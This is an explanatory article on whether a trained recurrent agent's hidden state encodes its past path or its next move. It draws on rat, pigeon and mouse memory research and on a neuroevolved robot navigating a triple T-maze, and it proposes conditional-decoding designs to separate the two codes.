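# Testing whether a trained recurrent agent encodes its next move or its past path

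## What prospective and retrospective codes are

A retrospective code represents where an agent has been, and a prospective code represents where it will go. Psychologists drew the distinction around 1980 while studying what rats and pigeons keep in memory during a delay, and neuroscientists later looked for both codes in the firing of brain cells. Researchers can also look for them in artificial neural networks that have learned to navigate mazes, with the advantage that they can record every unit at every step.

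### Recurrent policies and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and training adjusts the rule so that the agent collects more reward. The simplest neural-network policy maps the current observation, such as a camera image or a set of distance readings, straight to an action. A recurrent policy has a second input: the vector of unit activities left over from the previous step. This vector is the hidden state. With o_t for the observation at step t and h_t for the hidden state, the network computes

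h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

and then chooses an action from h_t. If the weights inside f stay fixed after training, whatever the network remembers from earlier in a run has to sit in the hidden state. Substituting the equation into itself gives h_t = f(f(h_{t-2}, o_{t-1}), o_t), and so on back to the first step. The hidden state therefore depends on the whole sequence of observations so far, although nothing guarantees that any particular one of them leaves a usable trace.

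Memory helps when the current observation leaves out something that matters for the choice, a condition called partial observability. In a T-maze, for example, a stem leads to a junction with a left and a right arm, and each arm has a path back to the foot of the stem. Suppose there is food only in the arm that the agent did not visit on its last lap. If the stem looks the same on every lap, a policy without memory has to turn left with the same probability p every time. It is correct when it turns the opposite way from its last lap, which happens on a fraction 2p(1−p) of laps, at most half. A policy that remembers the last arm can be correct every time. Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer (2023), in *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*, make this point in terms of prediction. For a rat that alternates perfectly, the probability of going left next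 is 0.5 if we know only that it is on the stem, and 1 if we also know that it came from the right arm.

### Decoding, and the two codes on one stem

Decoding a variable from h_t means predicting it from h_t with a separate model, called a decoder or probe. The researcher runs the trained agent for many laps, records the hidden state at a chosen spot, and labels each recording with the variable, such as the arm the agent enters next. The decoder learns to predict the labels from the recordings on some of the laps, and the researcher tests it on the others. Chance level is the accuracy a decoder would reach if the hidden state held no information about the variable, which is one half for two equally frequent arms. If the decoder reliably beats chance, the hidden state contains information about the next arm. The decoder plays no part in the agent's behaviour, and the network might not use the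 information that the decoder detects.

Duvelle and colleagues recommend viewing this geometrically for brain recordings, and the same approach applies to networks. Each unit has its own axis, so the activity at any moment is a point in a space with as many dimensions as units. As the agent moves up the stem, the point traces a curve. A decoder can tell left-bound from right-bound laps if their curves are separate, but not if they coincide. A population readout, which predicts from many units together, can succeed even where no single unit would pass a statistical test, because it combines many weak tendencies.

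Suppose an agent has entered the stem from the left arm and will turn right at the junction. The stem is a shared segment, meaning that several paths run through it, so the agent's location alone does not reveal where it came from or where it will go. The hidden state contains a retrospective code if a decoder can recover "came from the left" from it, and a prospective code if a decoder can recover "will turn right". It may contain both codes or neither.

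Strict alternation is a poor test, though. Every lap that starts from the left ends on the right, so a decoder could predict the next arm perfectly from a state that encoded only the last one. Distinguishing the codes requires laps on which the same past leads to different futures, or different pasts lead to the same future.

### Where the distinction came from

Zentall (2010), in *Coding of stimuli by animals*, credits Honig and Thompson (1982) with first clearly asking whether an animal that has to wait before it responds remembers the event before the wait or the response it will make afterwards.

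Some of the early evidence came from pigeons. In 1981 Honig and Wasserman showed the birds a red or green light and then, after a delay, a pattern of lines. For one group, the colour alone determined whether pecking would bring food. For the other, it depended on both the colour and the orientation of the lines. Both groups had the same two colours to remember, but only the first could decide during the delay whether to peck, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the delay grew. This suggested that the first group was remembering a coming response. Urcuioli and Zentall later noticed that this group could also expect food after one colour and none after the other. When they rewarded the birds both for pecking after one colour and for not pecking after the other, accuracy fell steeply again. Their result still supported a prospective code, but one for the expected outcome rather than the response.

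The best-known experiment used rats and a radial maze, a central platform with arms running out from it and food at the end of each arm. A trained rat collects the food with few repeat visits, and each repeat counts as an error. Cook, Brown and Riley (1985), in *Flexible Memory Processing by Rats*, let rats make 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 choices in a 12-arm maze, took them out for 15 minutes, and put them back to finish. To infer memory from errors, they assumed that a rat holds more information when it is keeping track of more arms, and that a delay disrupts memory more when the rat holds more information. Errors should then peak with a late delay if the rat remembers the arms it has visited, with an early delay if it remembers the arms still to visit, and with a delay in the middle if it remembers whichever set is smaller.

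Raw error counts would mislead, because a late delay leaves more arms to re-enter and fewer choices in which to do so. Cook and colleagues therefore measured a deviation from control,

DFC = V_e/O_e − V_c/O_c

where V_e is the number of returns, after the delay, to arms visited before it, and O_e is the number of arms the rat had correctly visited by then. V_c and O_c are the same counts from trials without a delay, divided at the same point.

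The damage was greatest when the delay fell in the middle. So that the result would not depend on this measure, in a further experiment the rats chose between only two arms after the delay, one visited and one new, and a guess was right half the time wherever the delay fell. The middle peak appeared again in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half the rats made too few errors to show any pattern.

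Cook and colleagues also looked at which arms the rats revisited. If a rat is remembering visited arms, and older memories are weaker, its errors should fall mostly on the arms it visited first. Across the experiments, seven of nine data sets with the delay after the fourth or sixth choice clearly showed this pattern, while in all nine with the delay after the eighth or tenth, errors were spread almost evenly across the visited arms. Cook and colleagues concluded that rats switch, within a single trial, from remembering visited arms to remembering arms still to visit. A simple switch doesn't easily explain why, when the delay after the tenth choice lasted 60 minutes, errors again fell mostly on the early arms, as though the rats had gone back to the list of visited ones. Either both lists survive for a while or rats can translate between them.

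Two of the three researchers soon proposed a rival explanation, that rats may remember only visited arms throughout a trial and become choosier late in it, when most arms are empty. Brown, Wheeler and Riley (1989), in *Evidence for a shift in the choice criterion of rats*, tested this by offering a single arm after the delay. The rat was rewarded for entering the arm if it was new, or for pressing a food cup in the centre if it was old. This separates how well a rat tells old arms from new ones (d′ in signal detection theory) from how readily it enters any arm at all (β). If rats switch codes during a trial, d′ should dip after a mid-trial delay and recover after a late one. It did not recover and if anything drifted downwards, while the rats became more reluctant to enter an arm as the delay came later. Brown and colleagues called the work preliminary and conceded that choosiness does not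 explain why the errors tilted towards early arms in only some conditions.

Pigeons had shown the same middle peak in a task that used five pecking keys instead of twelve maze arms. The peak disappeared when Gipson, DiGian and colleagues (2008), in *Radial Maze Analog for Pigeons*, chose the order of pecks at random and tested the birds with two keys. The delay then harmed performance equally wherever it came in the sequence. The switch is still a reasonable interpretation of the 1985 data, but it depends heavily on assumptions about what an error means.

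Cook and colleagues noted that the two codes in their maze could be "informationally equivalent", since anyone who knows the twelve arms and the visited ones can work out the rest. They were trying to detect the form of the memory, and used the length of the remembered list to do so. The equivalence matters more for neural networks than it did for rats. A decoder tests for content, so given a record of the visited arms, a flexible enough decoder would also report the unvisited ones, and would find both codes in an animal that had stored only one.

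### Splitter cells

Brain recordings let researchers look for these codes without inferring them from errors. The hippocampus was an obvious place to look, because rats need it for many spatial memory tasks and its "place cells" fire when the animal is at a particular location. In *Hippocampal neurons encode information about different types of memory episodes*, Wood, Dudchenko and colleagues (2000) recorded such cells while rats alternated left and right turns in a T-maze. Two-thirds of the cells fired differently on the stem depending on whether the lap was a left-turn or a right-turn one, even after accounting for differences in speed, heading and position. Researchers now use the term "splitter cell" for a neuron that fires differently on a shared segment depending on the past or future path.

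*Prospective and Retrospective Memory Coding in the Hippocampus* (Ferbinteanu and Shapiro, 2003) points out that because the rats alternated, the recordings could not show whether the cells reflected where the rat had been or where it was going. Frank, Brown and Wilson, also in 2000, had used a W-shaped maze in which rats went back and forth between the two outer arms through the central one. A cell's firing in the central arm could depend on which outer arm the rat had just left, on the way in, or which it would enter next, on the way out. Ferbinteanu and Shapiro report that 13 of 81 place fields (the patches of maze where a cell fires) in that study were retrospective and only 3 of 83 were prospective. Both kinds were much more common in their own rats, which ran in a plus-shaped maze that varied start and goal separately. There, 58% of fields in the start arms depended on where the rat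 was going, and 69% of fields in the goal arms depended on where it had started. With a looser definition of a place field, the figures dropped to 35% and 56%.

The reported share of splitters varies even more across the literature. Duvelle and colleagues put the typical share at 10% to 60% of the place cells active on the shared segment, but one plus-maze study in which a light marked the rewarded arm found essentially none, and another study, with a head-fixed rat on a moving treadmill, reported 82%. Part of this variation comes from how studies define a splitter. The treadmill study counted a cell as a splitter if its activity on the two routes did not correlate, whereas most studies require a significant difference in firing rate and use varying significance thresholds. Training history also seems to matter. Several studies that used barriers to force alternation during learning found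 high shares, but so did some that used no barriers.

The result can also depend on where one records. In one comparison that Duvelle and colleagues describe, 41% to 44% of cells on the stem were splitters when rats alternated without pause. With a delay at the foot of the stem, that share fell to between 4% and 15%, but 32% of cells distinguished the laps during the delay itself, so recording only on the stem would have missed most of the signal.

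More recent work uses the terms more broadly. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths*, recorded grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an open floor. They call a cell retrospective if its firing pattern is most regular when plotted against positions behind the mouse, on average about 15 cm back, and prospective if the pattern is most regular when plotted against positions ahead. This definition requires neither a shared segment nor a choice between paths, so counts of these cells cannot be compared with counts of splitter cells.

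### What "intention" means

Prospective codes are easily described as intentions. Zentall uses "response intention" for what a pigeon will do at the end of the delay. He distinguishes this from planning, which for him requires evidence that the animal is preparing for a need it does not yet have. Even behaviour that looks like planning may not qualify, and he gives the example of someone who pockets the car keys every morning, who may be doing so out of habit, without thinking of the drive.

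For a recurrent policy, "intention" means only that a decoder can read the future path from the hidden state, h_t, before the agent takes it. The word doesn't imply deliberation or awareness. A network that chooses each action from h_t must encode the coming turn, or at least its probabilities, by the time it reaches the choice point, where the agent must take one of several paths. Decoding the turn there is therefore expected. It is more interesting when the next path can be decoded well before the choice point, as it could for a robot simulated in 2021 in a triple T-maze. Even then, the signal could represent something simple. Duvelle and colleagues write that a prospective signal on the stem of a maze might represent the goal, the route, the current state of the task, or a simple rule such as "turn left at the choice point".

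Even if an agent's future path can be read from its activity, that activity may not steer the agent. Griffin and Hallock (2013) report in *Hippocampal Signatures of Episodic Memory* that rats with hippocampal lesions still alternate successfully when there is no delay. Splitter cells are plentiful in the hippocampus during that same task.

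## The triple T-maze experiment

Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, simulated an e-puck, a two-wheeled research robot about 7 cm wide, in a copy of a maze that neuroscientists use with rats. In the rat version, each of four arms holds a reward, and going back to an arm brings nothing more. Johnson (2022), in *Equivalence in Equivalent Places*, describes a working memory task in this maze that lets each animal organise its own strategy. Working memory is the short-term memory an animal uses during a task. Zou, Scott and colleagues wanted to know whether a small recurrent network could reproduce the rats' behaviour and some features of their brain activity. In their view, the task requires knowing where one is, where one has been and where to go next. They looked for all three in the network's hidden state and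 found the present location and the next path, but not the past path.

### The maze and its doors

Zou and colleagues built the 1.6 m by 1.25 m maze in Webots, a 3D robot simulator, and closely followed the dimensions and wall landmarks of the rat maze. From home, at the bottom, the robot drives up a central corridor to a T-junction. A left turn leads to a second junction, where it chooses between arms 1 and 2, and a right turn leads to the matching junction for arms 3 and 4. Just past each reward, the robot reaches a third junction and returns home along a corridor shared by both arms on that side.

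Doors limit the robot to two choices per lap, left or right at the first junction and left or right at the second. One door closes behind the robot at a junction to stop it from turning back, and another closes at the third junction to force it onto the nearer return path.

A trial starts at home, lasts at most 5,000 steps of 64 milliseconds (320 seconds), and normally contains several laps. Each reward counts once per trial, when the robot first comes within 6 cm of the reward's centre. The robot's sensors cannot detect the rewards, and the network has no other input that registers them. Any memory the network has of visiting an arm must therefore come from the images, distances and accelerations it received along the way.

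### The network and its update rule

The network has 91 inputs: eight proximity sensors, three accelerometer values and the 80 pixels of a 10-by-8 greyscale camera image. These feed 50 recurrent units, which also connect to one another, and the recurrent units feed two outputs that set the speeds of the left and right wheels. With x_k(t) for input k at step t, R_i(t) for the activity of recurrent unit i, and W for the connection weights, the update is

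s_i(t) = Σ_k W_ki x_k(t) + Σ_{j≠i} W_ji R_j(t−1)

R_i(t) = (1 − p) tanh(s_i(t)) + p R_i(t−1), with p = 0.01

The first line computes a weighted sum of the current sensor readings and the previous activities of the other 49 units. The tanh function then maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. The hidden state h_t is the list of all 50 activities, which are all zero at the start of a trial.

The last term carries a little of each unit's old activity forward. Zou and colleagues included it to avoid abnormal values. At p = 0.01 it adds almost nothing to memory, since only a hundredth of the old value remains after one step and a ten-thousandth after two. Any memory that lasts longer has to circulate among the units through the recurrent weights. It would need to last a long time, because the best robots took about 3,500 steps to finish four laps, or about 875 steps (56 seconds) per lap.

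The network shared control of the wheels with a separate obstacle-avoidance routine, which was meant to stop the robot from getting stuck in corners and at junctions. The routine used the proximity sensors to steer the robot away from the closest point of contact, and the simulation added its signal to the network's wheel speeds. The routine affected movement only when the robot was very close to an obstacle.

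### Evolving the weights

Most researchers train neural networks by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces an error. Zou and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm instead. Each candidate, or genotype, was a list of 7,150 weights: 91 × 50 into the recurrent units, 50 × 50 among them and 50 × 2 out to the wheels. A generation contained 50 genotypes, and each one's fitness was its average score over five trials. Genotypes with a higher rank had a better chance of becoming parents. The top 10% survived, and the algorithm replaced the rest with offspring that combined stretches of two parents' lists and then underwent random mutation. The mutation rate was 0.06, and the typical size of a mutation shrank over the run, with a standard deviation of

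0.3 × 50/(50 + m)

in generation m. That is 0.3 at the start and 0.06 by generation 200, when the run ended.

The score for a trial was

fitness = rewards obtained + portion of routes completed − 0.2 × repeats

The first term is the number of different arms visited, from 0 to 4. The second is the fraction of arm visits after which the robot got home, from 0 to 1. A perfect trial scores 5. A robot that visits three different arms, repeats one of them and gets home every time scores 3 + 1 − 0.2 = 3.8. The direct penalty for a repeat is small, but a repeat also uses time the robot could have spent reaching a new arm.

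Zou and colleagues tried adding a bonus for unused time but dropped it because the number of steps fell even without it. They also tried evolving only the output weights, with the input and recurrent weights fixed at random values, and evolving the output weights with either the input or the recurrent weights. None of these did as well as evolving all three sets.

The researchers ran the whole process five times and kept the best robot from each run. With its weights held constant, each of these five robots then ran 20 further trials, called demo trials, while the researchers recorded its position and its 50 recurrent activities at every step. All of the decoding results come from these recordings.

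### How well the robots did

During evolution, the best fitness so far, averaged over the five runs, levelled off close to 5. In the demo trials, mean fitness was only 3.65, and the trials lasted 4,644 steps on average, not far from the time limit. Zou and colleagues do not discuss the drop in fitness. Some drop is expected, because the best score in a run is the highest of thousands of five-trial averages and is probably partly due to luck.

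To find out what the performance depended on, the researchers ran ablations, which disable one part of a system at a time. In each one, they randomly shuffled one group of sensor values or one set of weights, reshuffling at every time step. The figures below are means with 95% confidence intervals. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the intact robots in a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, with a threshold of 0.01/6 (about 0.0017) to allow for six comparisons.

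| What was shuffled | Fitness | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 ± 0.14 | 4,644 ± 169 |
| Proximity sensors | 3.29 ± 0.16 | 4,774 ± 128 |
| Accelerometer | 3.49 ± 0.16 | 4,640 ± 131 |
| Camera | 3.21 ± 0.17 | 4,785 ± 67 |
| Input weights | 2.93 ± 0.085 | 4,981 ± 16* |
| Recurrent weights | 2.95 ± 0.11* | 4,946 ± 43* |
| Output weights | 2.84 ± 0.10* | 4,978 ± 22* |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network's dynamics were key to performance and that no single sense was essential. They suggest that the units respond to combinations of inputs, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity or conjunctive coding. Disrupting the senses still seems to have had an effect, though a smaller one. Shuffling the camera pixels lowered performance by 0.44 points, compared with 0.70 for the recurrent weights, and the confidence interval for the camera condition does not overlap that of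 the intact robots.

Shuffling the recurrent weights also disturbs everything else the hidden state contributes to, including steering, so the drop in fitness is not specific to memory. The study did not include a robot without memory for comparison.

### The order of visits

Rats in this maze develop individual habits, and many alternate between the left and right sides. The robots also developed habits, but none alternated. For each of the five robots, Zou and colleagues calculated the probability of going from one arm to each of the others on the next lap. Every robot had its own pattern, with some overlap. Three tended to go from arm 4 to arm 1, and three, including two of the same robots, tended to go from arm 3 to arm 1. Both moves went from the right side of the maze to the left. In one perfect trial, the robot visited the arms in the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

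Zou and colleagues think such routines may simplify the task by breaking it into chunks, such as first going right and then left. A routine also links the next arm to the previous one, though less tightly than strict alternation does in a single T-maze.

### Decoding location

The decoder compared activity patterns with stored averages. Zou and colleagues divided the maze into 110 bins of 8 by 10 cm, each roughly the size of the robot. For each trial they averaged the activity of every unit over all the steps that the robot spent in a bin, which gave a list of 50 numbers per bin. They then averaged these lists over the first 15 demo trials of a robot to get a template m_b for each bin b. The other five trials were for testing. Given an activity list r from a test trial, the decoder chose the bin with the nearest template:

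predicted bin = the b that minimises ‖r − m_b‖

where ‖r − m_b‖ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance in the 50-dimensional space of unit activities. The decoder has no weights to fit beyond the averages themselves.

Individual units did not seem to carry information about place. Some were highly active, some were silent and some oscillated. But the population readout predicted 58% of bins exactly, compared with less than 1% for random guessing among the 110 bins. Its average error was 3.1 bins, or about 25 cm. This result doesn't require memory, because the hidden state receives the camera image and the distances to the walls at every step, and these differ from place to place.

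### Decoding the next path and the past path

For the paths, Zou and colleagues made separate templates for each reward path on five corridor segments, again using 15 trials for the templates and five for testing. All four paths share segment 1, the central corridor before the first junction. Two paths share segment 3-1, just before the second junction on the left side, and the other two share segment 3-2, its counterpart on the right. On these three segments, the decoder had to predict which path the robot was taking.

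Segments 8-1 and 8-2 are the return corridors. A robot on segment 8-1 has come from arm 1 or 2, and a robot on segment 8-2 has come from arm 3 or 4, so the decoder had to identify which of two arms the robot had just left. This is a narrower task than identifying all the arms the robot had visited since the trial began. That longer record would be useful on segments 1, 3-1 and 3-2, where the robot is about to choose, but there Zou and colleagues decoded only the next path.

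| Segment | Variable decoded | Options | Accuracy with even guessing | Decoder accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Next path | 4 | 25% | 41% |
| 3-1 | Next path | 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 3-2 | Next path | 2 | 50% | 69% |
| 8-1 | Past path | 2 | 50% | 47% |
| 8-2 | Past path | 2 | 50% | 55% |

The three next-path results were well above chance in t-tests (p < 0.0001 on segments 1 and 3-1, and p < 0.005 on segment 3-2). Each result is based on only five test trials per robot.

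The 41% accuracy on segment 1 shows that the hidden state held some information about the coming path, but possibly only about the first turn. If the robot used the arms equally often, a decoder that always predicted the first turn correctly and guessed the second would be right half the time. The accuracies on segments 3-1 and 3-2 are for the second turn, after the robot has already made the first.

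Zou and colleagues report that the past-path accuracies, 47% and 55%, were not above chance. They give the test result only as "t-test > 0.05", which presumably means a p-value above 0.05.

The full paper is a preprint. Zou (2021) reprints the study in the dissertation *Neurorobotic Investigation of Biologically Plausible Neural Networks* and notes that the peer-reviewed version was a two-page poster, accepted for the 2021 companion proceedings of a conference on evolutionary computation. Zou also describes a follow-up in the same maze, in which robots evolved for 50 generations before the researchers introduced rewards, but leaves the analysis of those robots' recurrent activity for later.

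### What Zou and colleagues concluded

Zou and colleagues had expected to find both codes. They interpret the results from segments 1, 3-1 and 3-2 as a prospective code for where the robot intended to go. They compare the network with CA1, a region of the hippocampus where the combined activity of many cells predicts a rat's location and some cells predict its next turn.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the network did hold information about the past path, even though the decoder failed on the return segments. They call the result interesting, "since some knowledge of where the robot had already visited was necessary" for the performance they saw. Later they write, more strongly, that the network "must have had retrospective information" to keep repeats down. They reason that a robot can do the task well only if it remembers the paths it has taken. Because the robots did do well, they must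 have remembered, and the analysis must have missed it. Zou and colleagues suggest no reason why the decoder might have missed this information. In the abstract, they credit the network with working memory and do not mention the past-path result.

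## Designing a task that separates past from future paths

Zou and colleagues never decoded the next path and the past path at the same place. Their decoder could predict the next arm from the network's activity in the central corridor, but each robot's choices followed regular patterns, so the decoder may have used information about the last arm.

### When the last arm gives away the next

If an animal strictly alternates between left and right turns, its last turn determines its next, so researchers can label the same signal "past" or "future". Kinsky, Mau and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-modulated hippocampal neurons persist throughout memory-guided navigation*, recorded from the hippocampus of four mice that alternated between the two sides of a figure-8 maze. In the abstract, they describe splitter cells as encoding the animal's "prior trajectory", but they trained their decoder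 to classify the mouse's future turn. Both descriptions fit because they identified the splitter cells from correct laps only, on which every left turn follows a right turn.

The same thing happens with four arms if the agent has a fixed routine, such as visiting them in the order 1, 4, 3, 2 on every trial. One of the robots' perfect trials followed this order.

| Lap | Last arm | Arms visited so far | Next arm |
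|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 4, 3 | 2 |

No entry appears twice in any column, so each entry determines the rest of its row. A decoder that can read the last arm from the hidden state can also read the next, since 4 always follows 1, 3 follows 4 and 2 follows 3. An agent that counted laps but remembered no arms would pass both tests. An agent whose unit activities merely drifted during a trial would also pass, because the drift would distinguish early laps from late ones.

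### Conditional decoding

The remedy is to hold one variable fixed while decoding the other. Let P be the last arm, F the next arm and h the hidden state at a chosen spot. The mutual information I(h; F) = H(F) − H(F | h) measures how much h reduces uncertainty about the next arm. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The two tests use conditional versions of it:

I(h; F | P) = H(F | P) − H(F | h, P)

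I(h; P | F) = H(P | F) − H(P | h, F)

The first measure is how much the hidden state improves a prediction of the next arm when the previous arm is already known. The second is how much it improves a guess about the previous arm when the next arm is already known.

For the agent that always visits the arms in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, the last arm determines the next one. H(F | P) is therefore zero, so I(h; F | P) must also be zero, whatever the network encodes. This means that a zero here is not evidence against a prospective code.

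Suppose an agent in a T-maze alternates on 80% of laps and visits both arms equally often, and its hidden state h on the stem encodes the last arm P perfectly and nothing else. An ordinary decoder for the next arm F is correct 80% of the time, and I(h; F) is about 0.28 bits, so the result looks like a prospective code. But on laps that began from the left arm, the decoder always predicts "right", and always guessing "right" without seeing the hidden state would be just as accurate. I(h; F | P) is therefore zero, even though a real prospective code could have removed up to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. I(h; P | F) is the full 0.72 bits.

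In practice, a researcher can sort the laps into a table with a row for each past and a column for each future.

| | Next arm left | Next arm right |
|---|---|---|
| Last arm left | LL | LR |
| Last arm right | RL | RR |

Comparing cells within a row tests for a prospective code, and comparing cells within a column tests for a retrospective one. An agent that strictly alternates fills only LR and RL, which share neither a row nor a column, so neither comparison is possible.

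P must be a summary of the past, such as the last arm. The complete record of sensor readings since the trial began determines h, so h could add no information to that record. A positive I(h; F | P) shows that h contains information about the next arm that the last arm does not supply. That information could still come from further back, such as from the arm before last or the number of laps so far.

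For the robot, the table would need five rows (four arms, plus "none yet" for the first lap) and four columns. Zou and colleagues report part of this data, the moves that each robot made with a probability above 0.33, which is about the probability of each move if the robot chose evenly among the three other arms. If a robot tends to go from arm 3 or 4 to arm 1, a trace of having come from the right side of the maze already predicts arm 1 when the robot is on segment 3-1, choosing between arms 1 and 2.

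Such traces could explain some or all of the next-path decoding. A decoder that knew only the last arm could be correct on a fraction

Σ_p Pr(P = p) max_f Pr(F = f | P = p)

of laps, which is how often the robot makes its favourite move from wherever it has just been. If that happened on 41% of laps, a perfect memory of the last arm could account for the whole result on segment 1. The first lap provides a further clue, because the robot then starts at home with all its activities at zero, instead of arriving from a return corridor.

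Twenty demo trials of four or five laps each give 80 to 100 laps per robot, or four or five per cell if the laps were spread evenly across the table. The simulation ran about 30 times faster than real time on a desktop computer, so another 1,000 full-length trials would take about three hours. But extra trials won't fill a cell if the robot never makes the corresponding move.

### Tasks that fill the table

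The plus maze that Ferbinteanu and Shapiro used pairs every start with every goal. A rat starts in the north or south arm and finds food in the east or west arm, which gives four paths: NE, NW, SE and SW. SE and SW laps have the same past in the south arm but different futures, while NE and SE laps both end in the east arm but have different starts. The robot's maze is similar in having next-path segments before a choice and past-path segments after it. But the robot ran its laps without a break, so on segment 3-1 it could have come from any of the four arms, whereas a rat in the south arm had always started there.

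The order of trials matters too. If a rat runs all its eastward laps before its westward ones, cells whose firing drifts with time will appear to distinguish the two goals. Lap number creates the same problem for an agent with a fixed routine. Duvelle and colleagues suggest a design such as A-A-B-B-A, which returns to the first condition at the end.

A plus maze does not allow both comparisons in one place. In *Retrospectively and Prospectively Modulated Hippocampal Place Responses Are Differentially Distributed*, Catanese, Viggiano and colleagues (2014) used a visual discrimination task instead of alternation in a continuous T-maze, and obtained all four combinations of origin and destination on a common path.

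If the task uses cues, their timing is crucial. In *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences*, rats alternated sides on some laps and followed a visual cue on others, and the cued laps included returns to the same side. However, the rats could not tell which kind of lap they were on until they reached the junction. On the stem, the goal they could expect from memory was therefore always opposite the last one, even on laps that ended in a repeat. The laps cover all four combinations of last and next turn if we sort them by the turn the rat took, but only the two alternating combinations if we sort them by the turn it could have planned on the stem.

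One experiment that Duvelle and colleagues describe shows that an animal's planned turn can differ from the turn it makes. Animals alternated between arms unless a cue signaled which arm to enter. When the cue came late on the stem, they still chose the cued arm, but their splitter cells kept indicating the other arm until after the decision.

Researchers can also force an animal to take a particular path. In *Theta Rhythms Coordinate Hippocampal–Prefrontal Interactions in a Spatial Memory Task*, a barrier sent rats left or right at random, and the rats then had to choose the turn that matched the side they had started from. Random forcing stops an animal's habits from determining its past path, but the rule in this task still tied the correct choice to the forced turn. The rats were correct 83% of the time and ran 15 to 25 trials per session, which leaves about three or four error trials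 per session to cover the other two combinations of past and future turns.

Forcing a random future path gives a useful negative control. The gerbils in *Low rate hippocampal delay period activity encodes behavioral experience* ran two virtual mazes in random order, so their brain activity between trials could not contain information about which maze was next. If a decoder seemed to predict it, the analysis would have to contain a mistake. The doors in the robot's maze could force a random arm on one lap, then either leave the next lap free or force a random arm again as the control.

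### Using the agent's errors

An agent's own mistakes can also supply the missing combinations of past and future paths. *Early Spatial and Contextual Coding Deficits in Hippocampal CA1 Precede Performance Decline* (Li, Go and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare healthy mice with mice that model Alzheimer's disease. Each mouse ran with its head fixed in a maze that floated on air, and it earned a reward for entering the arm opposite the last one. Correct laps were therefore LR or RL, and errors were LL or RR. The analysis included only sessions with at least three errors on each side.

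For each splitter cell and each centimetre of the 16 cm stem, Li and colleagues compared pairs of lap types with a rank-sum test and converted the p-value into a dissimilarity, D = −log10(p). Two of these comparisons are between laps with the same past, and two are between laps with the same future. Li and colleagues took the smaller value from each pair and combined them into a bias score:

D_past = min{D(LR, LL), D(RL, RR)}

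D_future = min{D(RL, LL), D(LR, RR)}

bias = (D_past − D_future) / (D_past + D_future)

A cell that encodes only the past fires similarly on LL and LR laps, so its D_past is low and its bias is close to −1, while a cell that encodes only the future has a bias close to +1. In healthy mice, splitter cells had a strong bias towards the past and shifted towards the future only near the choice point. In the Alzheimer's mice, the bias towards the past was weaker, including further back on the stem. The study also included a decoder trained to predict the upcoming turn, but only on correct laps, so that result could equally reflect the previous turn.

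Errors are not a random sample of laps, though. If a mouse comes from the left but misremembers having come from the right, it will follow the alternation rule and turn left. On this LL lap, a purely retrospective cell fires as it would on an RL lap, which makes it look prospective. Duvelle and colleagues describe a study with a similar result, in which activity during a delay sometimes matched the wrong type of lap and the animals then tended to go to the wrong arm. Both groups of mice in Li and colleagues' study made about the same proportion of errors, but if misremembering caused a larger share of them in the Alzheimer's mice, that alone could produce the apparent shift towards the future.

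Other errors happen even though the memory is correct. In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024) studied two monkeys that had to remember two colours. A cue then showed which colour to report, which the monkeys did by looking at the matching colour on a wheel. Sometimes they reported the other colour. Neural recordings suggested that they had usually remembered both colours correctly but selected the wrong one after the cue, although one monkey also showed some signs of an earlier mix-up.

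The wheel is a good way to separate memory from planning. Its rotation changed on every trial, so the monkeys could not know which eye movement to make until it appeared. Their activity during the delay could therefore encode the colour but not the movement.

A maze could work similarly. At the junction, the agent would see two panels in random left-right order. One would show the landmarks of the arm it had just visited, and the agent would earn a reward for turning towards that panel. On the stem, the hidden state could then encode the last arm but not the correct next turn.

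### What "past" and "future" can stand for

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "retrospective" and "prospective". Alleman and colleagues call a trial "retrospective" if the cue comes after the colours and "prospective" if it comes before them. Even in a maze, "next path" and "past path" can each refer to several variables, and a decoder trained on one may be decoding another.

| Variable | Meaning | Comparison that would isolate it |
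|---|---|---|
| Next turn | Left or right at the next junction | Same past, different next turn |
| Whole trajectory | The full route ahead | Same next turn, different later turn |
| Goal | The place where the reward is | Different goals, with the route so far and the next turn the same |
| Policy | A rule for acting, such as "turn left at the choice point" | Same turn from different starting places |
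| Task state | Which arms will give a reward now | Same path, different arms rewarded |
| Last arm | The arm just visited | Same set of visited arms, different order |
| Arms visited | Every arm visited so far in the trial | Same last arm, different earlier arms |

Most experiments separate only some of these. Duvelle and colleagues point out that a cell that distinguishes SE from SW laps in the plus maze could encode the goal, the route, the next turn or which arm holds the reward. A cell that distinguishes NE from SE laps cannot be encoding the goal or the rewarded arm, because both laps end in the east. But it could still encode the starting arm or the turn, which is a left from the north and a right from the south.

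Mazes with two choices in a row can distinguish encoding of the next turn from encoding of the whole trajectory. In a double-Y maze, rats ran up a central stem towards one of four goal boxes, and their splitter cells distinguished left-left from left-right laps. One could run the same test on the robot by taking only the laps that turn left at the first junction and decoding arm 1 versus arm 2 from network activity in the central corridor. If the decoding failed, the network might encode only the first turn.

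Each arm of the robot's maze has only one route, so even successful decoding would not show whether the network encoded the goal or the route to it. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* points out that each box in the double-Y maze also had its own route, so firing that seemed to signal a destination could have signalled the route to it. Duvelle and colleagues cite two experiments with more than one route to the same goal, in which splitter cells distinguished the routes. Another such experiment found no splitter cells in one of its three tasks.

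Changing the task while keeping the paths the same shows whether a signal depends on more than the path. In another plus-maze study that Duvelle and colleagues discuss, the same rats ran the same paths either from memory or by following a cue. In both tasks, about 40% of cells were retrospective splitters and about 20% were prospective splitters. But about half of the prospective cells in one task stopped being splitters in the other, while more than 80% of the retrospective cells kept their type. This suggests that many prospective cells depended on both how the rat was choosing and where it was going.

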